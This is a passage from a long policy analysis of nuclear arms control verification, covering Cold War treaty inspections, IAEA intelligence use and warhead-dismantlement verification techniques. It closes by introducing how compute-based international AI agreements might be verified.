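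The agreements gave those systems legal protection. One of them, the ABM Treaty, restricted defences against long-range missiles. Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's copy, commits each party "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification of the other Party" and bans "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". The second agreement, an interim one on offensive missiles, contains the same clauses in the text posted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist, credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent of openly accepting this kind of monitoring.

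The protection had limits. Neither side had to change its current construction or assembly practices, so a government that already built missiles under a roof could continue. The treaty protected only monitoring that respected "generally recognized principles of international law", so it covered satellites but not spy planes in foreign airspace. A joint commission discussed ambiguous cases, and each side decided what information to give it.

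### What a state can see from outside

Satellites are good at counting large objects that stay in one place, so the interim agreement limited launchers, such as silos and submarine tubes, which analysts could see being built. Analysts could not see warheads, since a silo looks the same from orbit whether its missile carries one or ten. Missiles on trucks are harder to count than silos because they can move between photographs.

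Signals intelligence helped count warheads. A missile on a test flight radios measurements to its engineers, and an eavesdropper can use them to estimate the missile's size and how many warheads it releases. The method fails if the measurements are encrypted, and it requires listening posts in the right places. In the 1979 revolution, the United States lost two posts in Iran that had tracked Soviet launches. It later made up some of the loss with stations in western China, run jointly with the Chinese government.

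The test-ban treaty's seismic stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, although the explosion was smaller than one kiloton. A state could muffle a small test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and the smallest tests are hard to tell from mine blasts or minor earthquakes. Seismic stations also cannot detect weapons that a state builds without testing.

These limits soon caused arguments in the United States that neither side could settle using satellites. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* described how the optimism of 1972 gave way to scepticism, partly because the Soviet Union seemed to be developing ways to hinder American monitoring.

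### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors for decades, but around the Reykjavik summit of October 1986 it agreed in principle to intrusive checks on intermediate-range missiles. By July 1987 it had also accepted parts of the American plan, including data exchanges and on-site inspection, according to a negotiating history from the Aerospace Corporation. Washington had proposed inspections of suspect sites almost anywhere, but it then dropped the idea when American intelligence agencies and defence companies considered what Soviet inspectors might ask to see.

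The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed that December, let each side send up to 30 resident inspectors to one plant in the other country. According to The American Conservative, the factory-gate monitoring at Votkinsk originated when the Soviets wanted to keep some SS-20 missiles and the United States insisted on permanent inspectors to watch production if any remained. The Soviets then gave up the whole class of missile, but the plant also assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a first stage similar to the SS-20's, so the Americans still wanted inspectors there.

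American inspectors could patrol the plant's perimeter, watch the exits continuously and inspect railcars large enough to hold a banned missile. They also installed CargoScan, an X-ray system that imaged missiles inside the railcars. Soviet officials objected to parts of the system, and in March 1990 the two sides agreed on changes that met those concerns without weakening the check. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes this as the only major dispute of the early years.

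The first 22 Soviet inspectors reached Magna, Utah, on 2 July 1988. They monitored a private company's plant, which the Federation of American Scientists history calls "extraordinary". The general in charge said American escorts accompanied them "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more".

Away from the factories, the treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. That makes 185 over thirteen years. Inspectors also made other visits to establish the initial numbers and watch the destruction of missiles.

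The United States and the Soviet Union had equal inspection rights under the INF Treaty. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that in roughly the first year the United States carried out 245 inspection missions and the Soviet Union 97. There was more to inspect on the Soviet side, which eliminated 1,846 missiles under the treaty, compared with 846 on the American side. The treaty therefore led to more inspections where there was more to check, unlike the IAEA's practice in nuclear-weapon states.

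Some of the burden fell on countries that had not negotiated the treaty. Soviet inspectors could visit American-run missile sites in Belgium, and the Belgian Chamber of Representatives noted that nobody could predict how many visits Belgium would receive, because the quota covered all American sites together.

### Counting warheads under START and New START

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) extended inspections to long-range weapons. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, and that the two powers tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before applying them to these more important forces. START I also let American inspectors stay at Votkinsk until the treaty expired in December 2009.

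| Treaty | Years of inspections | Yearly quota for each side | What inspectors checked | End of the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF | 1988–2001 | 20 short-notice visits, then 15, then 10 | That no banned missiles remained at listed sites or left the monitored plant | 2019 |
| START I | 1995–2009 | 28 | Declared missiles, launchers and bombers, and that a chosen missile carried no more warheads than its type allowed | 2009 |
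| New START | 2011–2020 | 18 | Declared missiles, launchers and bombers, and the actual number of warheads on a chosen missile | 2026 |

New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Each side could conduct ten Type One and eight Type Two inspections a year, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Type One inspections took place at bases with deployed weapons, while Type Two inspections covered only non-deployed weapons, such as missiles in storage.

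On a Type One visit to a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile there carried. The inspectors picked one missile, the hosts removed its nose cone and covered the warheads, and the inspectors counted the covered objects, so they learned the number without seeing the design. Counting was simpler but less accurate for bombers. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* notes that the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

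Suppose a base declares 50 missiles with one warhead each, but ten of them secretly carry three. An inspection that opens one missile has a 20% chance of finding the violation, and five such inspections would have a 67% chance if the cheating continued. The cheater would gain only 20 warheads, about 1% of the limit. Inspections on this scale could not rule out small violations, but a militarily useful one would require cheating at many bases, which the other side would probably detect.

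Supporters of New START had to explain why it allowed ten fewer inspections a year than START I. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* argues that one Type One visit collected information that had previously required two inspections. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that inspectors had only 35 Russian sites to cover, compared with 70 in four former Soviet states under START I. It quotes Admiral Mullen, the senior American military officer, as saying that there were "almost twice as many inspections per facility". If each visit is counted once, the rate rose only from 0.4 to about 0.5 visits per site each year. It doubles only if each Type One visit counts as two.

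The United States and Russia used practically every inspection New START allowed them. Each carried out all 18 of its inspections in the first year, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. By October of the second year, the United States had made 14 and Russia 12, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. State Department figures in *Fears grow of new nuclear arms race as key U.S.-Russia treaty expires* put the total at 328 inspections, along with more than 25,000 notifications. Inspections stopped in March 2020, just after the ninth treaty year. Nine years at the maximum rate would have come to 324.

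### Why the two powers let each other in

Under New START, Russia and the United States accepted inspectors for nine years at working missile bases, where the weapons were neither obsolete nor due for destruction. The treaty was therefore a harder test of whether great powers would consent to inspection than the chemical weapons inspections were.

Reciprocity gave each government information it badly wanted in return for what it revealed. It also kept each from demanding procedures it was unwilling to undergo, as the American retreat in 1987 showed, and let each respond in kind if the other mistreated its inspectors. In the first weeks at Votkinsk, treatment of the two teams was "a significant issue", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, and Soviet officials often raised how the Americans were treating the Soviet inspectors in Utah. An IAEA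 member that admits inspectors to its plant has no agency plant to inspect in return.

The arrangement also suited two states with similar arsenals. A state with far fewer weapons may depend on hiding their locations, so it would lose more than it gained by exchanging the same information. China has long made a version of this argument and never joined the American-Russian treaties, although it accepted mutual inspections of troops near its borders under a 1997 agreement with Russia and three Central Asian states.

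Reciprocity also made the inspections fragile. When the two sides discussed resuming them in 2022, Russia complained that Western sanctions on flights and visas kept its inspectors from working in the United States while Americans could still reach Russia. It barred inspections that August. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, and the United States responded with countermeasures. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, by contrast, a state cannot stop inspections because another state has treated it badly.

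### What is left in late 2026

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and the INF Treaty ended in August 2019 after Washington accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest verification systems, and he counts the detection of banned weapons among their successes. But INF inspections had stopped in 2001, so American intelligence made this discovery, and governments without comparable means had to decide whether to believe it.

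New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its central limits for another year, but Washington never formally replied, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said that month that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. The offer was "without verification", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026). An American assessment had already found that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, and inspectors at the bases would have given the United States a better chance of knowing.

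The United States and Russia still have an agreement to notify each other of missile launches, as do Russia and China. The Deep Cuts Commission's *After the New START treaty* proposes extending these agreements to all five nuclear-weapon states. The agreements do not include inspections. Each side can still photograph the other's silos by satellite, but the treaties in which they promised not to obstruct this are no longer in force.

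On 19 November 2026 Presidents Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) commits them to "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation, but does not mention limits or verification. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. The omission may be significant, but it is weak evidence of a change in policy.

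### Everyone else's view of the great powers

The superpowers' methods offered little to countries without satellites. To remedy this, French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing asked the UN General Assembly's 1978 special session on disarmament to create an International Satellite Monitoring Agency. It would have monitored compliance with arms control agreements and observed crises on behalf of all members.

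A UN expert group reported in 1981 that the idea was technically possible. The agency could begin by interpreting images from national satellites, then build its own receiving stations and finally launch its own satellites. The group estimated the annual cost at well below 1% of world military spending. Neither superpower supported the plan, and the UN never set up the agency. The agency would have needed the superpowers' satellites at the start, but they had little reason to give up their advantage, and it would have photographed their bases along with everyone else's. France launched its own civilian observation satellite in 1986.

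The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty partly realized the French idea with its shared sensor network. Governments with good satellites can still present stronger evidence when they request an inspection, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must approve the inspection.

Until the treaty enters into force, no country can request an inspection. The United States alleges that China has resumed nuclear testing, and in 2026 officials from the two countries quietly discussed the allegation on the sidelines of other meetings, the Arms Control Association reports. Other governments have the network's data but cannot send inspectors to the test site.

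Commercial satellites have narrowed the gap between states' monitoring abilities more than diplomacy has. Companies now sell images sharp enough to show objects about 30 centimetres across, a quality that only a few governments had during the Cold War. In 2021 researchers at American non-governmental organisations found more than 200 missile silos under construction in the deserts of western China, using commercial images that any foreign ministry could have bought.

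A small state that buys commercial satellite images still needs analysts who can recognize a silo under construction, and the images show nothing of a missile's warheads or a government's communications. Governments also control the companies that sell the images. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images provided through an American government system. Buyers can turn to European or Chinese suppliers, which reduces any one government's control, but a small state still needs another country's permission to observe a great power this way.

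### Intelligence for the inspectors

The IAEA has no spies or satellites of its own. Under its statute, members should provide information they judge helpful, and the agency also buys commercial images. Baker describes how national intelligence agencies voluntarily give tips to inspectors looking for undeclared sites, who then investigate. The best-known cases show that these tips can be essential but can also be false.

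The IAEA's own laboratory work first showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. American satellite images then revealed the two suspected waste sites, at Yongbyon. In February 1993 the IAEA showed the images to its Board of Governors, then demanded a special inspection, which North Korea refused. North Korea objected, correctly, that the agency was acting on intelligence from a country still formally at war with it, but this did not explain the laboratory results.

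Iraq provides the best and worst examples of American intelligence given to inspectors. In June 1991 it helped them find trucks carrying away uranium enrichment equipment that Iraq had hidden. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as the inspectors photographed the convoy. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that supposedly proved Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The agency quickly found that they were forgeries, and Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion began.

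Inspectors can also lose their independence in the exchange. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that the United States had used the separate UN commission for Iraq's other weapons to collect intelligence for its own purposes. A government that suspects inspectors of spying for its enemies has a reason to obstruct them even if it is hiding no weapons, so other governments find it harder to tell whether it is hiding any.

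The evidence on Iran came from both intelligence and inspections. From 2005 the United States and other members gave the IAEA documents describing work on explosives, a missile warhead and uranium processing. Iran called them fabrications. In 2011 the agency said that more than ten member states had contributed information and that it considered this information credible overall. In its final assessment in 2015, the agency found that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a bomb before the end of 2003, and it found no credible sign of such work after 2009. Israel later supplied leads from an archive it had taken from Tehran in 2018. Prime Minister Netanyahu publicly named a warehouse at Turquzabad that September, and inspectors' samples from the site the next year contained particles of processed uranium. The Board's 2025 finding of non-compliance stemmed from undeclared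 sites of this kind.

Critics, including Iran and Russia, argue that this system steers inspectors towards the enemies of states with good intelligence. The states that supply the intelligence choose which countries to report on and when. In 2008 ElBaradei complained that the United States had not told the agency about a suspected Syrian reactor until months after Israel bombed it. Accused states may also be unable to examine the evidence, because suppliers often forbid the IAEA to hand over their documents. Iran, for example, had to answer some allegations about its past nuclear work without copies of the documents behind them.

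The agency replies that it treats intelligence as one source among many, checks it against its own measurements and open information, and draws its own conclusions. Its handling of the forged Niger documents is good evidence for this, since it contradicted its most powerful member on the eve of a war. The Turquzabad samples also support the claim, because people who doubted Israel's motives could still look at what the inspectors had found.

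But checking each tip carefully cannot correct a bias in which tips the IAEA receives. If one government sends the agency 20 accurate reports about a rival and none about an ally, the agency can verify every one and still look harder at the rival. The agency's own routine work gives it some protection against this. South Korea, an American ally, disclosed in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%, after new reporting duties under the Additional Protocol made the experiments hard to leave out. The Board expressed serious concern but did not report South Korea to the Security Council. The case differed from Iran's because the quantities were far smaller and South Korea cooperated, but critics have a point that South Korea was judged by friendly governments.

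No supply of tips would make the five nuclear-weapon states subject to the same scrutiny, since they have no comprehensive safeguards agreements to violate.

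## Checking that warheads are dismantled without revealing their design

New START inspectors counted covered objects on a missile without finding out whether each one was a real warhead. They did not need to know, because the treaty limited warheads and a fake would have counted against the side that installed it. A treaty on dismantling warheads would instead give states a reason to hand over fakes, since they could take credit for destroying them and keep the real weapons.

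According to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, the United States dismantled 12,088 warheads between 1994 and 2023, and France and Britain have also dismantled retired warheads. Other governments have to rely on their word. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) write in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of warheads under an agreement with another party.

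### Why inspectors may not look inside

According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), many people argue that the NPT's ban on helping other countries make nuclear weapons stops governments from telling inspectors what a warhead contains and in what amounts. Shea, who ran the IAEA office that worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the ban also applies to the IAEA.

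Military secrecy, not the NPT's ban on helping other states get nuclear weapons, stops the United States from showing a warhead to Russia, which already has the bomb. An enemy who knew the design might find its weaknesses. Two nuclear powers could agree to trade some of these secrets, but the NPT leaves non-nuclear-weapon states no such option. According to a memo published by the Stanton Foundation (2018), these states may still demand a direct role in judging compliance with a disarmament agreement that has many members.

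Inspectors therefore need a test that accepts every real warhead, rejects every fake and reveals no other information. In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) set out these requirements and noted that no technology had met them all after several decades of research.

### Following a warhead to the dismantling hall

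If a treaty required a state to dismantle 100 warheads, inspectors would begin with a chain of custody, an unbroken record of where each warhead has been and who could have touched it. They would watch technicians remove each warhead from its missile and lock it in a container. Both sides would attach seals that show damage if anyone opens the container, and inspectors would check the seals at every later stop.

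Before the dismantling, the inspectors search the empty hall with radiation detectors. They then leave and guard the doors while technicians take the warhead apart. The technicians bring out the plutonium in one container and the explosives in others, and the inspectors check that the containers of explosives hold no plutonium. The inspectors then search the hall again for any plutonium left behind.

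A hidden hatch in the wall would defeat these checks, so inspectors also have to trust how the building was constructed. Shea's working group thought that plants processing warhead material would have to follow architectural plans agreed by both sides.

Even a perfect chain of custody shows only that the object in the dismantlement hall is the one removed from the missile, so inspectors still need a measurement to confirm that it is a warhead.

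### Attributes behind an information barrier

Ordinary instruments can identify a warhead, but they reveal too much about its design. In July 1989 American scientists placed a gamma-ray detector on a missile launch tube aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava* and detected uranium-235 and plutonium-239 in a real warhead. Better readings would help an observer work out the design.

The attribute method tests whether an object has properties that a warhead should have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 emit gamma rays of different energies, so a detector can estimate their proportions. Combining these proportions with a neutron count gives the mass. An information barrier hides these results while a computer compares them with agreed limits and lights a green or red lamp.

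In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian officials a system for checking warhead parts without revealing their design. They used it on a plutonium part from a real weapon, and the Russians saw only the system's indicator lamps. This remains one of the few such demonstrations for a foreign government on a real weapon component, though it took place outside any treaty.

The main weakness of attribute tests is that an object can have the right properties without being a warhead. Suppose the test requires at least 2 kg of weapons-grade plutonium. A warhead part containing 4 kg would pass, but so would a rough lump of 2.5 kg. The host would lose the 2.5 kg of plutonium but keep the warhead. Raising the minimum to 3.9 kg would catch the lump, but would also reveal to inspectors almost exactly how much plutonium the design uses. Attribute tests are therefore better suited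 to verifying that plutonium has been put out of use than to counting warheads.

### The Trilateral Initiative

Russia, the United States and the IAEA took the attribute method furthest in the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002. They wanted the agency to monitor plutonium and uranium that the two countries no longer needed for defence, including material still in the form of warhead parts. Shea (2001) explained in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that converting all the material into unclassified forms first could take decades.

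Each government would choose what to submit but could never withdraw it. The parties therefore rejected the existing voluntary offers, under which the United States had submitted ten tonnes of highly enriched uranium and two tonnes of plutonium in 1993 but could withdraw them. They also rejected adding special terms to the old agreements, which might have looked like a privilege for nuclear-weapon states.

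The parties considered every measurement method the IAEA used elsewhere and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They settled on three attributes for plutonium:

- The object contains plutonium.
- It has at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as weapons plutonium does in both countries.
- The mass exceeds an agreed minimum, which could differ between facilities.

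The inspectors would not try to establish that a part had come from a warhead. The parties had considered having them do this, and also having them follow warheads from the moment they left their missiles, but thought the security problems were too great.

After the measurement, sealed containers would go to a plant that removed the secret properties of their contents. Inspectors would watch the plant's perimeter and enter once a year under managed access. They would measure the plant's output by the normal IAEA methods.

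The secrecy would leave a gap in the accounts at this stage. Suppose 1,000 containers, each holding at least 2 kg of plutonium, enter the plant and 3,500 kg comes out. The inspectors know that at least 2,000 kg went in, but they cannot tell whether the true figure was 3,500 kg or 3,800 kg. A loss of 300 kg could therefore go unnoticed in the accounts, and only the guard on the perimeter might detect it.

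The parties also worked to a looser standard than the IAEA applies in Japan. They assumed a government would have to take back about 1% of the monitored stock to make a strategic difference. Under a separate agreement in 2000, each country had committed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium, most of which Shea expected to come under the initiative. One per cent of 34 tonnes is 340 kg, or more than 40 significant quantities. Shea defended different standards for states that already had thousands of weapons, but said they would have to converge with the ordinary ones as disarmament went on.

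In 2002 the three parties' joint working group reported "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from doing the task. That was somewhat generous, since a year earlier Shea had called checking the agency's instruments its "most challenging" task, and the first system for a specific facility was only then under contract. Still, the parties had essentially agreed on arrangements for a Russian storage site at Mayak and an American one at Savannah River.

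New governments in both countries then chose to "call it a success, and walk away", as Shea later put it. Neither signed an agreement to put the system into practice. Shea and Rockwood argue that the model agreement could still serve as the basis for new agreements between the IAEA and nuclear-weapon states.

### Matching a warhead to a trusted one

The template method avoids the problem of the rough lump by comparing each object with a warhead that the inspectors trust. To get this reference, they would make an unannounced visit to a missile base and pick a weapon at random. A state is unlikely to keep fakes on working missiles, so the weapon's location is evidence that it is real. Both sides would then guard it, and every other warhead of the same type would have to match it.

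Storing measurements of the reference warhead would create a secret file that governments want to avoid. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, a Princeton-led team of Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) therefore tested a way to compare objects without recording such measurements. The idea comes from zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for showing that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

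In their experiment, a beam of neutrons passes through the object and leaves bubbles in tubes of gel behind it. The bubbles stay in the gel, and anyone can count them. The counts alone would give a crude picture of the object, so the host privately exposes the tubes to neutrons beforehand. Suppose 1,200 bubbles would form in a tube with no object in the way, and the real warhead lets through enough neutrons for 700. The host preloads that tube with 500. After the test it contains about 1,200, and so does every other tube. The inspector learns nothing about the warhead, because she would have seen the same result with no object there.

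A fake that lets through enough neutrons for 800 bubbles would bring the total to 1,300 instead of the expected 1,200. A count of 1,200 typically varies by about 35 by chance, so an excess of 100 is suspicious even in one tube.

The host could try to preload the tubes to suit a fake. To guard against this, the inspector randomly assigns the sets of tubes to the objects, including the reference. Suppose the host presents nine fakes along with the reference and preloads nine sets of tubes to suit the fakes. The one correctly loaded set has a 10% chance of going to the reference, in which case everything matches. Otherwise there is a mismatch, and if the test misses mismatches 10% of the time, the host's total chance of escaping detection is 10% plus a tenth of the remaining 90%, or 19%. A second round with fresh tubes and a new random assignment would reduce this to 3.6%, and a third to 0.7%.

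Vavrek and colleagues point out that it is hard to distinguish isotopes of the same element with fast neutrons, so a host might replace valuable weapons material with a cheaper form. Their group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology uses gamma rays instead, which each isotope absorbs at its own energies. The beam passes through the warhead and then through a foil of secret composition made by the host. Inspectors can compare the combined signals from two warheads, but they cannot separate the warhead's part from the foil's. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) describes a similar method that uses slower neutrons.

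The table gives the main results, several of them in standard deviations. A difference of five standard deviations would arise by chance less than once in a million tests.

| Experiment | Stand-in for the warhead | Fakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippe and colleagues | Aluminium and steel cubes | Four altered patterns of cubes | Three clearly rejected; one differed by an amount that chance would produce 1.3% of the time |
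| Vavrek and colleagues | Depleted uranium plates in plastic | Lead in place of half or all of the uranium | Fakes differed by 4.6 to 10.7 standard deviations, the honest object by 1.7 |
| Engel and Danagoulian | Cylinder of molybdenum and tungsten | Wrong proportions of the metals; a box in place of the cylinder | All rejected, the wrong proportions in about five minutes and the box only after rotation |
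| Kowitt and colleagues | Thin foil of highly enriched uranium | Depleted uranium | Fake differed by six standard deviations |

The Princeton team's weakest result came from replacing a single steel cube with an aluminium one. An inspector who rejected only objects with less than a 1% chance of being genuine would have accepted the altered object. Longer exposures would help, but the parties would have to agree in advance how small a difference matters.

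None of the four experiments used plutonium or a real warhead part. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million could examine a realistic uranium design in 15 to 20 minutes from each angle, while the hardest plutonium design would take about five hours. For the neutron method, Engel and Danagoulian calculate that a warhead's explosives could weaken the beam about a thousandfold, so technicians would first have to remove the plutonium core, called the pit. Inspectors would then have to keep track of the pit inside the dismantling hall, where they can see least.

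Genuine warheads of the same type may also differ slightly from one another. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), a simulation of a similar neutron test, left open how much this would matter. Large differences could make genuine warheads fail the test, or reveal information to inspectors that the test was meant to hide.

### Instruments that neither side trusts

The host worries that an inspector's instrument will secretly record the warhead's properties, while the inspector worries that the host's instrument will pass any object it measures. Under the Trilateral Initiative, Russia and the United States would each have built the instruments used on their own territory, and the IAEA would have tested them on plutonium samples, some meant to pass and others to fail. Those tests would catch a crude fraud, but a hidden switch could make an instrument give correct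 results during the test and false ones afterwards.

Modern chips make the problem worse because they contain millions of parts too small for X-ray inspection. Some researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose chips are easier to examine. Kowitt and colleagues avoided digital electronics and built an information barrier from about 500 simple components, most of them widely available.

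Their device relies on slower neutrons taking longer to reach a detector. Uranium-235 absorbs many neutrons of one particular energy, which arrive about 56 millionths of a second after the neutron pulse. The circuit counts neutrons arriving between 54 and 58 millionths of a second, and again between 95 and 105, where uranium absorbs few of them. It discards the rest. The inspector reads the two counts from a row of lights and divides the first by the second. The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted uranium fake. The host also placed a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam, so the counts depended on both the foil and the object.

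To guard against altered parts, Kowitt and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side supply several copies of the instrument. The host chooses all but two to take apart and check for alterations, then allows the remaining two to be used interchangeably. With ten copies, if a fraud needs two altered ones, the chance that both escape inspection is one in 45, or about 2%. If a single altered copy were enough to steal a secret, its chance of escaping would be 20%, so a cautious host would want many more copies.

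The experiment did not test the device against a fake with the right material in the wrong shape, and the team has yet to work out how to check the detector, the cables and the power supply. Even so, a few hundred visible parts are much easier to argue about than a sealed chip. Baker expects inspectors of AI chips to need similar methods for protecting secrets.

### Exercises with non-nuclear-weapon states

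Britain and Norway began working together in 2007 to find out whether a non-nuclear-weapon state could take part in such checks. In an exercise in Norway in June 2009, they swapped roles, with Norway playing a nuclear-weapon state called Torland and British specialists playing inspectors from a non-nuclear-weapon state. The inspectors used seals, cameras and radiation detectors to track the dismantlement of a mock weapon, which contained a cobalt source instead of plutonium.

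The exercise showed that a team from a non-nuclear-weapon state could help design and run the whole procedure without receiving weapon secrets. Because it used no real warhead, it did not test whether instruments could distinguish a real warhead from a fake. The two countries also built a joint information barrier to detect weapons-grade plutonium, so Norwegian scientists helped make the equipment as well as observe it. In December 2010 they held a second exercise in Britain on managed access to a weapons site.

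The United States launched the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification in December 2014 to carry on this kind of work with more countries. It now has 28, including France and Britain, along with the European Union and the Vatican. China and Russia observed its first phase but did not take part in the second.

Germany and France organised the best-known field exercises for the Partnership, at the Jülich research centre in Germany in 2019 and 2022. International teams of inspectors followed a mock warhead through dismantlement, again with a substitute for the fissile material. In 2019 specialists also compared detectors at Belgium's nuclear research centre in Mol, using fuel that contained real plutonium. These trials tested whether people from many countries could agree on procedures and whether the detectors worked, but none involved both real plutonium and a weapon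 design that had to be protected.

At a working meeting in Oslo in June 2025, the Partnership proposed further exercises on transporting warheads. That year the UN General Assembly set up a group of 21 experts on disarmament verification, which will meet between January 2027 and September 2029. The vote was 170 to 2, with the United States, which had founded the Partnership, and Russia voting against.

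### Technical objections and political ones

Defenders of lighter checks on nuclear-weapon states can fairly say that secrecy rules out the checks other states undergo until warhead parts have been converted. An inspector in Japan can measure a batch of plutonium precisely, while one in Russia or the United States might see only a green light, because the shape and composition of the parts are secret. After conversion, inspectors could measure the material by the usual methods, although Shea estimated that processing 34 tonnes in each country would take about 20 years. Secrecy is a reason to make checks less precise during that time, but a poor reason to omit them.

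The evidence for checking warheads themselves is weaker. Weapons laboratories would have to try the template and zero-knowledge methods on classified designs, because tests on steel cubes cannot show how a weapon designer might deceive them. A government would also have to let inspectors choose a weapon from a working missile and then share custody of it, which no government has accepted. Neither the INF Treaty nor New START required anyone to prove that a warhead was real. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors measured neutrons from Soviet missile canisters to check that they held the permitted missile and not a banned one. New START inspectors could use detectors to confirm that an object was not nuclear.

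Some recent setbacks had nothing to do with instruments. In 2018 the United States cancelled the plant that would have turned its surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel, and officials have since proposed making new warhead pits there. Russia suspended the agreement on the 34 tonnes in 2016 and passed a law withdrawing from it in October 2025, which better information barriers would not have prevented.

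Dismantling checks also don't cover the warheads a state keeps. If it declares 3,000 and has 3,100, inspectors could watch it dismantle 1,000 real ones without noticing the other 100. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a partial remedy, in which a state issues a coded commitment for each warhead. Other governments cannot read the entry behind the code, but they would notice if the state changed it. When inspectors reach a site, the host reveals the entries for that site so they can compare them with what they find. Mathematical proofs would show that the entries still hidden comply with the treaty. The system would make a false declaration harder to maintain over the years, though it would not detect a warhead that the state never entered.

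If a state gave up all its weapons, inspectors could concentrate on its nuclear material. The co-chairs of a working group under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons argued in January 2025 that inspectors could verify such disarmament without access to weapon secrets. South Africa's case offers some support. The country dismantled its six bombs before it joined the NPT in 1991, and IAEA inspectors later checked its records and remaining uranium without seeing an assembled weapon. But South Africa had made only enough highly enriched uranium for a handful of bombs, and the much larger Russian and American production records would leave far more room for error.

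## How AI agreements could be verified and where the inspections would fall

Inspectors can seal and track a warhead, but a trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy in minutes, and inspectors could never be sure they had found every copy. Proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore start with the chips used to train and run the models.

Most proposals would limit large training runs, in which thousands of chips work for weeks or months to adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Some would also restrict research into better training methods or the uses of finished models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a rule requiring developers to test how much a powerful model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely.

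*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to prevent the creation of AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would prohibit another run of that size.

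Other proposals set much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would prohibit training above a set amount of compute. The limit is 10²⁴ FLOP in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two.

Chips are easier to control than data or algorithms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says that training needs buildings that draw a lot of power, that governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and that the number of computing operations can serve as a rough measure of capability. Compute, the processing work that chips do, therefore plays a role in proposals for verifying AI agreements similar to that of plutonium and enriched uranium in nuclear safeguards. But inspectors can find traces of uranium decades later, while a data centre that broke the rules last month may look no different today.

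Whether an AI agreement could be verified depends on its rules. In a July 2025 Oxford University report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could already verify agreements to pool AI resources, but not rules on what data centres compute. They expected that five years of serious work would make such rules verifiable, but that checks on AI in weapons would remain limited even then.

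### Finding the chips

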